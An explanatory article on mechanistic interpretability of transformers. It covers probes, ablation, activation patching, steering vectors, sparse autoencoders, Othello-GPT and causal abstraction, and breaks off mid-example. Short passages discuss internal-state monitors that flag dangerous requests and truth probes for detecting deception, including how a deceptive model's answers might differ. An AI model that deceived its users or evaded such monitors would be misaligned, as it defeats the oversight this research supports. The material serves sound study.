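# When an internal representation in a transformer drives its outputs: use, stability, compositionality and interpretability

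## What is inside a transformer, and what the question asks

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network used in nearly all large language models. These models take in text and give a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To get these probabilities, they compute many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to establish what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output. They can often recover a fact about the text from the numbers, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They need different evidence to show that the model relies on that fact when it produces its output, that the fact has the same form elsewhere, or that they have described it correctly.

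### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words if they are common and pieces of words otherwise. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a detailed walk-through for Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. In that model, "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, an ordered list of numbers (512 in Pythia-70m), stored in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting state for the token's position in the text.

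The states then pass through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70m and several dozen in larger models. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the state at each position, all shorter than the state: a query, a key and a value. In Pythia and other models that generate text from left to right, the head then compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so two vectors that point the same way get a high score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these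 weights, and an output matrix converts the sum into a vector as long as the state.

The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix expands the state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and a second matrix reduces the result to the original length.

Neither part overwrites the state. Both add to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

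In Pythia, attention and the MLP start from the same incoming state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for the more common design, in which the MLP starts from the state after the attention output has been added. The running total has the same form in both designs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to every later layer, unless some layer cancels it.

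After the last layer the model takes the state at the final position and computes its dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, or logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities:

probability of token w = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

In this formula, the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit of "are" exceeds the logit of "is" by 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

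The vector at a given layer and position is an internal state, or activation. Many papers, including the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, also call it a "representation". In a stricter usage, a representation is a state, or part of one, that carries information about some property and that the model uses because it carries that information.

### The keys to the cabinet

English verbs agree with their subjects, which gives researchers a convenient test. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested LSTMs, an older kind of network, on a task they called number prediction. The network receives a sentence up to the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", would take "is". Linzen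 and colleagues call such a noun an attractor. It is there so that a network that simply matches the verb to the most recent noun will give the wrong answer. Researchers still use these sentences to test current models. For example, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an experiment on six transformers, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using 1,200 prompts that pair nouns like "key" and "keys" with attractors like "cabinets" and "cabinet".

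The layout of a transformer makes the example more interesting than it looks. The model predicts the verb from the state at "cabinet", which began as the embedding of a singular noun. Anything about "keys" that bears on the verb has to reach this position through attention. Solinsky and Pakhomov propose a route for "The man I saw yesterday", as a hypothesis to test. For the keys, it would run like this:

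1. The embedding of "keys" already contains a pattern that marks a plural noun.
2. In some attention head, the value vector at "keys" contains a pattern of its own with the same meaning.
3. The query at "cabinet" matches the key at "keys", because both contain a pattern that links a verb to its subject. The head therefore gives "keys" a high weight and copies its value vector across.
4. The head's output matrix turns the plural-noun pattern into one that favours a plural verb, and this enters the state at "cabinet".
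5. The vectors for "are", "have" and "do" in the final step share that pattern, so their logits rise.

One piece of information takes several numerical forms along this route. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or numerical pattern, from the content, which is what the pattern stands for. The vehicle changes between steps 1 and 2, while the content stays the same. At step 4 the content arguably changes too, from "this noun is plural" to "produce a plural verb".

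### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

There is little reason to expect each of the 512 numbers in a residual stream state to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of states, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different individual numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a line in the space of internal states, defined by a list of weights, one for each number in the state. The dot product of the state with those weights measures how far the state lies along the direction. With three numbers instead of 512, the dot product of a state (2, 1, −1) and a direction (0.5, 1, 0) is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A subspace is the flat region that several directions span, such as a plane.

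The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties of the text as directions. In symbols, for an internal state h and a property with value z, there is a direction b such that

z ≈ b · h

For grammatical number, z might be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The idea goes back to work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the hypothesis.

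The formula covers only half of what people usually mean by it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate reading a property from writing it. On the writing side, the state is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Reading property 1 with direction b₁ then gives z₁(b₁ · a₁) + z₂(b₁ · a₂) and so on. The result is close to z₁ when b₁ · a₁ is 1 and the other products are close to 0. The direction that best reads a property may therefore differ from the direction that writes it, so a researcher who finds one may still have to look for the other. The state can also represent more properties than it has numbers if few of them are active at once and some interference is tolerable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this superposition.

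The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version says only that some of them are, which is almost impossible to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) concludes that a testable claim has to name the model, the place inside it, the property and the set of texts. For example, "Pythia-70m has a plural direction" leaves out the place and the texts. A testable version would say that one direction in Pythia-70m's state after layer 3 separates singular from plural subjects in sentences with a prepositional phrase.

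A subject in English is either plural or not, so if a reading of 1 already means "plural", it is unclear what a reading of 3 would mean. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for such either-or properties, the size of the reading reflects how strongly the input supports the property or makes it salient for predicting the next token.

### The tools

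The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from internal states. For the keys example, the researcher would collect the states at the last word before the verb in many sentences, label each subject singular or plural, and fit a direction b and a constant c so that b · h + c is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The probe does not change how the model runs.

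The next three tools change the state mid-run and compare the outputs. Ablation removes part of the state, or replaces it with something uninformative, to see what the output loses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the part to 0, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction b of length 1, one can subtract (b · h)b from the state h, which removes the state's component along b.

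An interchange intervention replaces part of the model's state on one input with the value it takes on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and records the states from both. The researcher then runs the first input again with the chosen part of the state set to its value from the second, and checks whether the prediction changes from "are" to "is". *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, uses prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, with "Paris" or "Rome" as the output to compare. The terminology varies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing and resample ablation among the other names for activation patching, and some researchers also use "patching" for plain ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation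 patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms and keeping ablation and steering separate from them.

Steering pushes the output in a chosen direction by adding a vector v to the state h, which becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often a difference between two averages, such as the average state on plural sentences minus the average state on singular ones. Steering relies directly on the linear representation hypothesis, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links the reliability of steering to the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

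All of these methods work best when the researcher already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs no such guess. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each state as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Mueller and colleagues give the standard form, in which an encoder computes the strengths f of the entries and a decoder rebuilds the state from them:

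f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to 0, the W's are matrices, and the b's are constant vectors. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of f at 0. For Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries on vectors of 512 numbers. A person or another language model then names each entry, for example "plural noun", after looking at the texts on which it is active. Nobody has a list of the model's true units to check against, so a good reconstruction is only indirect evidence that the entries are units of the model's computation. The names are a further interpretation.

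### Four questions about one pattern

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the state at "cabinet", and the probe correctly reads "plural" from it. At least four questions remain open.

A probe may find the subject's number in a state even if the model doesn't use it there. The later layers might compute the verb from something else, such as a second copy of the number that attention retrieves from "keys" in a higher layer, and the pattern under the probe would then be a by-product. Ablations and interchange interventions test whether the model uses the information, and most criteria for calling a state a representation depend on whether it does. Causal abstraction makes the question more exact by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that finds the subject, looks up its number and picks the verb.

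A representation is stable if it encodes the same information in the same way across inputs and training runs. The same direction might mark plural subjects in short sentences but not in "The landmarks this article lists here", one of the harder examples from Linzen and colleagues. The direction might also change when the sentence appears in the middle of a long conversation. A second copy of the model, trained from a different random starting point, might represent plural subjects differently.

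Does the representation of number combine systematically with other information? The verb depends on tense as well as number. If the model represents the two separately, changing only the number should turn "are" into "is" in one context and "were" into "was" in another, without changing the tense. The model also has to keep track of which noun has which number. A state that held "plural" and "singular" without tying them to "keys" and "cabinet" would not determine the verb.

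"Subject number" may be the wrong name for the pattern. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural, the first noun is plural, there is a plural noun somewhere to the left, and a plural verb should follow, so the pattern could represent any of these. Other sentences help distinguish them, such as "The cabinet with the keys", which has a plural noun but a singular subject. Pronouns can help too. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished, and nobody could find", the next word should be "them". Changing the pattern may affect this pronoun if the pattern represents the subject's number, but should not if it only promotes plural verbs.

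Answering one question does not settle the others. A model could use a pattern in every sentence of a test set but carry the same information differently in ordinary conversation. It could also use a pattern everywhere, but the accurate description of that pattern could be "plural noun nearby".

Practical uses of interpretability assume some of the answers. A monitor that reads internal states and raises an alarm, say when a model is about to help with a dangerous request, depends on the pattern keeping its content on inputs unlike those in the monitor's training data. The monitor could work for a while even if the model does not use the pattern, but then only past correlation would connect the alarm to the behaviour. Steering requires a pattern that affects the output, and adding two steering vectors at once works as intended only if their effects combine. An explanation of why a model did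 something must also label the pattern correctly. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. In the second case, the model could refuse a harmless question about that group and answer a toxic request that mentions no group.

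## Information that is present and information that is used

Imagine a model that sums up the subject of a sentence in two numbers, (n, g). The number n is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, while g is 1 for a feminine noun like "sisters" and −1 for a masculine noun like "brothers". From this state, the rest of the model computes a single output, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is":

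output = 2n

For "sisters" the state is (1, 1) and the output is 2, so the model ranks "are" above "is". A probe with the direction (0, 1) reads gender perfectly from every state. But changing g from 1 to −1 leaves the output at 2, while changing n from 1 to −1 changes the output to −2 and the verb to "is". The state contains both number and gender, but the model uses only number to choose the verb.

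The toy example also shows how an experiment can go wrong. Suppose all the plural nouns in a researcher's sentences are feminine and all the singular ones are masculine. Then n and g always match, and training a probe for gender may well produce the direction (0.5, 0.5). An edit along that direction also changes n, so the verb changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses gender to determine the verb.

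Whether the model uses g also depends on the task. It might use g a few words later, when it has to choose between "she" and "he".

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds this distinction into an account of what it takes for a model to represent something. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, she proposes three criteria:

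- **Information:** the pattern of states carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The "pattern" is the set of all states the model produces across a task's inputs. A single state carries no information by itself, much as you can't interpret a code word without knowing the code.

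Harding tests for information with a probe. The criterion holds if someone can train a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The reasoning comes from information theory, where the information that states h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss is at least H(Z | h), so the states carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the property. For example, if half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the states then carry at least 0.9 bits of information about grammatical number.

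To test for use, she defines an "ablate" intervention, which changes a state so that probes become less certain about the property while probes for other properties give almost the same answers as before. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information. In the toy example, setting n to 0 prevents a probe from recovering number but does not affect a probe for gender, and the model then gives "is" and "are" equal probability. Setting g to 0 does not affect the verb.

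Real models are harder because nobody knows how the later layers read the property. Harding therefore requires the edit to work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Otherwise the edit might defeat one probe while the later layers still read the property in another way, and the researcher would miss a real use. The edit must also leave other properties unchanged, so that the researcher doesn't infer a use that doesn't exist. Her example is the sentence "The man with the children … at us", which the transformer BERT has to complete with "waves" or "wave". An edit aimed at grammatical number could also scramble the information about which words belong together. BERT might then assign similar probabilities to both verbs even if it never used the number information.

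No experiment can try every probe or control for every property. Harding accepts that experiments only approximate her definitions and that representation therefore comes in degrees.

A "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by moving the state until the probes decode the true value. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The state may represent the subject as singular, or it may have the number right and something may go wrong later. If correcting only the number in the state makes the model more likely to write "are", then the state misrepresented the subject.

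The definition requires that a state can be wrong, partly because researchers often study models to explain their mistakes. "It had the subject's number wrong" explains a mistake only if the state can be wrong about number, and a state that carries no information about number is not wrong about it.

An account of what a pattern stands for must also explain how the pattern can be wrong. A pattern might appear for plural subjects but sometimes also for "The key to the cabinets". If it stood for whatever it occurs with, its content would be "plural subject, or singular subject near a plural noun", and it would never be wrong. Calling the second case an error requires a standard for what the pattern is supposed to stand for. Harding's test uses the true label and the task, which makes some outputs better than others. Some philosophical theories instead use the history of selection or learning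 that produced the pattern.

### Strong probes and erased concepts

A probe is itself a small model, and because internal states preserve much of the input, a sufficiently powerful probe might work out the subject's number from the words even if the language model never did. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to being stuck on the clues in a scavenger hunt, where it doesn't help that someone cleverer could follow them. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes. The model's later layers form a large nonlinear network that could learn anything such a probe can, so if the probe succeeds, it is plausible that those layers could read the information, though this doesn't show that they do.

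Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, are another check. As Harding explains them, the researcher randomly reassigns the label for each type of input and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. For grammatical number, this might mean keeping the label of "keys" but swapping the label of "cabinet". A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. If it succeeds, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the model.

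Concept erasure uses probes to build an ablation. In iterative null space projection, a method from 2020, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict a concept, removes the component it uses from every state, and trains a new probe on the result. The researcher repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict the concept, then checks whether the model's outputs have become worse.

Harding sees two problems with treating this as a clean test of use. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property after the erasure, so later layers might be able to as well. The erasure can also damage other properties. Suppose a model reads grammatical number with the direction (1, 0) and tense with (0.6, 0.8). For the state (1, 1), the tense reading is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Erasing number leaves (0, 1), which lowers the tense reading to 0.8. Some overlap is unavoidable when a state represents more properties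 than it has dimensions. To judge the damage, researchers have compared the erasure with the removal of a random subspace of the same dimension.

An ablation that does not change a model's output is also hard to interpret. Yetman points out that an output can have several causes, each sufficient on its own, and later parts of the model can sometimes make up for what an ablation removes.

### From grammatical number to belief

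Researchers also want to tell from a model's internal states whether it takes a statement to be true, for example to detect deception. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for calling a representation "belief-like": accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on topics where the model ought to know the answer. It corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and early work on truth probes shows why it isn't enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the datasets included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80%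 to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably detected another property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. Adding negations fixes only part of the problem, because a dataset of settled facts can't show whether a probe detects "true" or, for example, "true and easy to verify online".

Coherence also requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change whether the model believes it. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it has to be either even or odd. However, many other properties are about as coherent as truth, such as "most Westerners believe this".

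Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This matters partly because researchers want to use such a probe where they don't know the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from a 2023 study, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

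Herrmann and Levinstein mean much the same by use as Harding does, but their version is harder to test. If an edit turns a noun from plural to singular, the verb should become singular too, but the expected effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. They imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. After an edit that pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might recommend a newspaper instead. A model trying to deceive its user would also rely on true beliefs, but its answers would look quite different. They don't list misrepresentation as a separate requirement, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value.

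### Othello-GPT

A 2022 experiment on the game Othello remains one of the clearest attempts to show both that information is present in a model and that the model uses it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can flip many times in a game.

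*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The model predicts the next move from a list of previous moves, without being given the board or the rules.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with the move C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

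They then trained probes to read from the state whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of roughly 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the transformer's best layer, compared with about a quarter on the untrained network.

The state may contain only the list of moves, with the two-layer probe computing the board from it. The untrained network is partial evidence against this, because its states also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe fails on them. But training might have arranged the moves in a form that happens to suit the probe, without the model ever using a board.

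To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the model:

1. They gave the model a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. They adjusted the state x in small steps until the probe reported the new board. Each step was x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss for the new board and α is the step size.
3. They repeated the edit in each later layer. This was necessary because the model tended to restore the original disc in the layer after the first edit.
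4. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the mismatches.

Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

If the later layers worked only from a list of moves, we would not expect an edit that satisfies the probe to produce the legal moves of the edited board. The results on the unreachable boards are especially hard to explain this way, since no list of moves leads to those boards. The low error counts also suggest that the edits left most of the board intact, because the model still had to find the legal moves that depend on other squares. This is indirect evidence for the kind of control Harding asks for.

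Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a closely related one is linear. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

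A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of a disc is

colour = m × p

If the state stores m and p along two separate directions, a linear probe for colour computes w₁m + w₂p + c. This would have to be positive when m and p are equal and negative when they differ. But its values for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do its values for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then 2c would have to be both positive and negative, so no such probe exists. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognized all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%, which is consistent with the 75%.

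Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding a vector in each layer. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, about as many as the more complicated method. They also found that the model's reliance on the board is limited, since from about the middle of the game it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in the endgame, with 0.112 errors on average, so the researchers suspect that the model has several ways of finding legal moves.

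Othello-GPT is far from a modern language model, and its world has only 64 squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats the results as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorizing patterns. It defines a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves the world's structure. The edits support the narrower claim that this model has an internal representation of the board, which affects its moves.

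### Three kinds of claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. Evidence from one rung, they stress, doesn't support claims on a higher one. For subject number, the ladder looks like this:

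| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe read the subject's number from the state at "cabinet"? | Number is decodable from this layer. | Whether the model represents number here |
| Intervention | Over many sentences, does changing this state change how often the model writes "are"? | The change affects the verb under the tested conditions. | Whether this is the mechanism for agreement, and whether it works in new kinds of sentences |
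| Counterfactual | The model wrote "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Would a certain change to the state have produced "are"? | The change would have corrected this one output. | Whether it would correct others |

Probes belong on the first rung, as do the names that people or language models give to sparse autoencoder entries, if the only evidence for a name is that it predicts when the entry is active. In both cases a hidden common cause could explain the result. For example, an earlier layer might encode some other property that affects both the state at "cabinet" and the verb. Ablation and steering belong on the second rung, as do the Othello edits when a researcher averages the errors over 1,000 cases.

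Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence, changing its internal state the second time, to see what that specific change does to the output. But the more interesting question is usually what the model would have written if it had represented the subject as plural and everything else had stayed the same, and nobody knows exactly which numbers in the state to change to test that.

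Harding's "correct" intervention addresses a question of this kind. Harding points out that an interchange intervention only approximates it. Copying the state from another sentence with a plural subject shows what the model would have done in that sentence's state. To treat this as a correction, the researcher has to assume that the copied state represents number correctly and matches the original in every other respect.

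### Where reading and control come apart

A successful probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as an example of accurate probes whose directions don't reliably change behaviour when used for steering. The model may not use the information the probe detects, or the best direction for reading a property may differ from the best direction for changing it.

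Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a larger test with seven models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. The property was the language of the text: English, Chinese or Spanish. For each layer, Srivastav collected states from pairs of translated sentences and picked out, from the main directions of variation, the one that best separated the two languages. The steering formula was

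h′ = h + α · Δ · d

where d is the chosen direction and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. With α = 1, the edit moves a state by the typical gap between languages.

In one setting, steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese along the language direction at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. To test whether any push of that size would change the output language, Srivastav also added random vectors of the same length, and only 2.7% of the characters were Chinese. For steering from Chinese to English, 0.1% of the characters were Chinese with the language direction and 86.6% with the random vectors, close to the 89.0% without steering.

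These controls rule out general disruption, but outperforming them is easier than it may sound. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the language direction and to almost any other. A direction for the Chinese script rather than the language would probably have outperformed the random vectors too. But steering worked between English and Spanish, which share a script, so script is a less likely explanation. The strength of the edit also matters, because at α = 5 the state moves five times the usual distance between languages, perhaps to places that ordinary text never reaches. Steering from Spanish to Chinese gave complete control at layer 20 with α = 1, which is better evidence that the model itself relies on the direction.

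Srivastav also ablated the language component in Qwen 3.5-2B while the model was writing Chinese. Removing it in the early and middle layers made little difference, even though steering towards English worked across a broad range of layers. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. A direction can therefore separate two languages at a given layer, and even control which one the model writes, when the model doesn't need it there. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation of language.

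Steering a model towards one behaviour can also impair its other abilities. Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92.0% of 200 school science questions correctly without steering and 80.5% with moderate steering towards Chinese. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

The opposite case, in which a representation controls outputs but can't be decoded, is less common in this literature. Othello-GPT comes closest. In 2022, linear probes for black and white discs did poorly, yet editing the model's internal board state changed its moves as intended. Two-layer probes could decode that board state, so the information was present. The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour, while the model stored whether the disc belonged to the current player or the opponent.

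A researcher can in principle control a model's output through a part of its state that contains nothing to decode. The toy state could include a third number, d, with the output equal to 2n + 3d. If d is 0 for every sentence anyone writes, a probe can learn nothing from it. Setting d to −1 would still change an output of 2 to −1, and the verb from "are" to "is", even though d has never affected the verb on any real sentence.

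## Matching a network to an algorithm

Each experiment so far tests one pattern, such as a subject's number or the discs on a board. To explain how a model gets a verb right, a researcher also has to say what the model does with the pattern. One proposal is that it finds the subject, looks up its number and picks a matching verb. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing such proposals. The researcher writes the proposal as a short algorithm, then makes corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network. If these changes always have corresponding effects, the algorithm is a simplified but accurate description of the network.

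### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An algorithm is a causal model if we treat its steps as the variables. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the numbers in its states, and its rules are the equations of its layers.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology called hierarchical equality. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. They do if the objects are identical within each pair, as with two identical diamonds and two identical faces, or if they differ within each pair. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons and some other species have not succeeded at it.

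With four inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, while later variables still follow their own rules. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), B₁ and B₂ are both 1, so C is 1. Setting B₂ to 0 changes C to 0, even though the third and fourth inputs are still equal.

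### The commuting condition

This algorithm has seven variables, and a network may have thousands. To compare them, the researcher needs a function τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. A second function, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in some chosen set,

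τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

We can either intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. The condition holds if both orders give the same result, and mathematicians then say that the diagram commutes. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) defines the abstraction error as the mismatch between the two results.

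For subject-verb agreement, the researcher might replace the network's plural pattern with a singular one and find that the verb becomes "is". In the algorithm, setting the subject's number to singular should also give "is".

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match of this kind doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction is a stricter version that does determine this, by assigning every variable in the algorithm its own group of units in the network. The groups can't overlap, but some units may belong to no group.

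### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that solves hierarchical equality. It takes four numbers x₁ to x₄ and has two hidden layers of four units each. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer compares the pairs with each other:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

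k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). An output of 0 means the pairs show the same relation, and a positive output means they don't.

| Input | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Same relation |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | Different relations |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | Same relation |

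All three answers are correct. The last two weights have to be negative, although one version of the paper prints them as +0.99. If they were positive, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) would produce 1.98 and lead to the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction*, which has a larger version of the same network, gives a formula with minus signs.

To show that the network follows the algorithm, we need to match its variables to the algorithm's and intervene. Correct answers aren't enough, since there are other ways to solve the task. The units h₁ and h₂ correspond to B₁. They can't both be positive, so they are equal only when both are 0, which happens when x₁ = x₂. In the same way, h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

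With (1, 0, 0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source, we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base. The first layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer changes to "different relations". In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0, so C becomes 0, which also means "different relations".

The version in *Causal Abstraction* uses three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The network matches the algorithm in every case.

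The match also depends on which inputs we allow. The algorithm describes the small network exactly when every input is 0 or 1, but not when inputs can be any number. For example, (1, 0, 200, 0) gives y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network outputs "different relations" although both pairs are unequal.

### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. When researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality, they couldn't match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units, because information about both was spread over the same units. They could match the two variables after rotating the space of states.

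*Causal Abstraction* has a simple example of why rotation helps. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two middle units are

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

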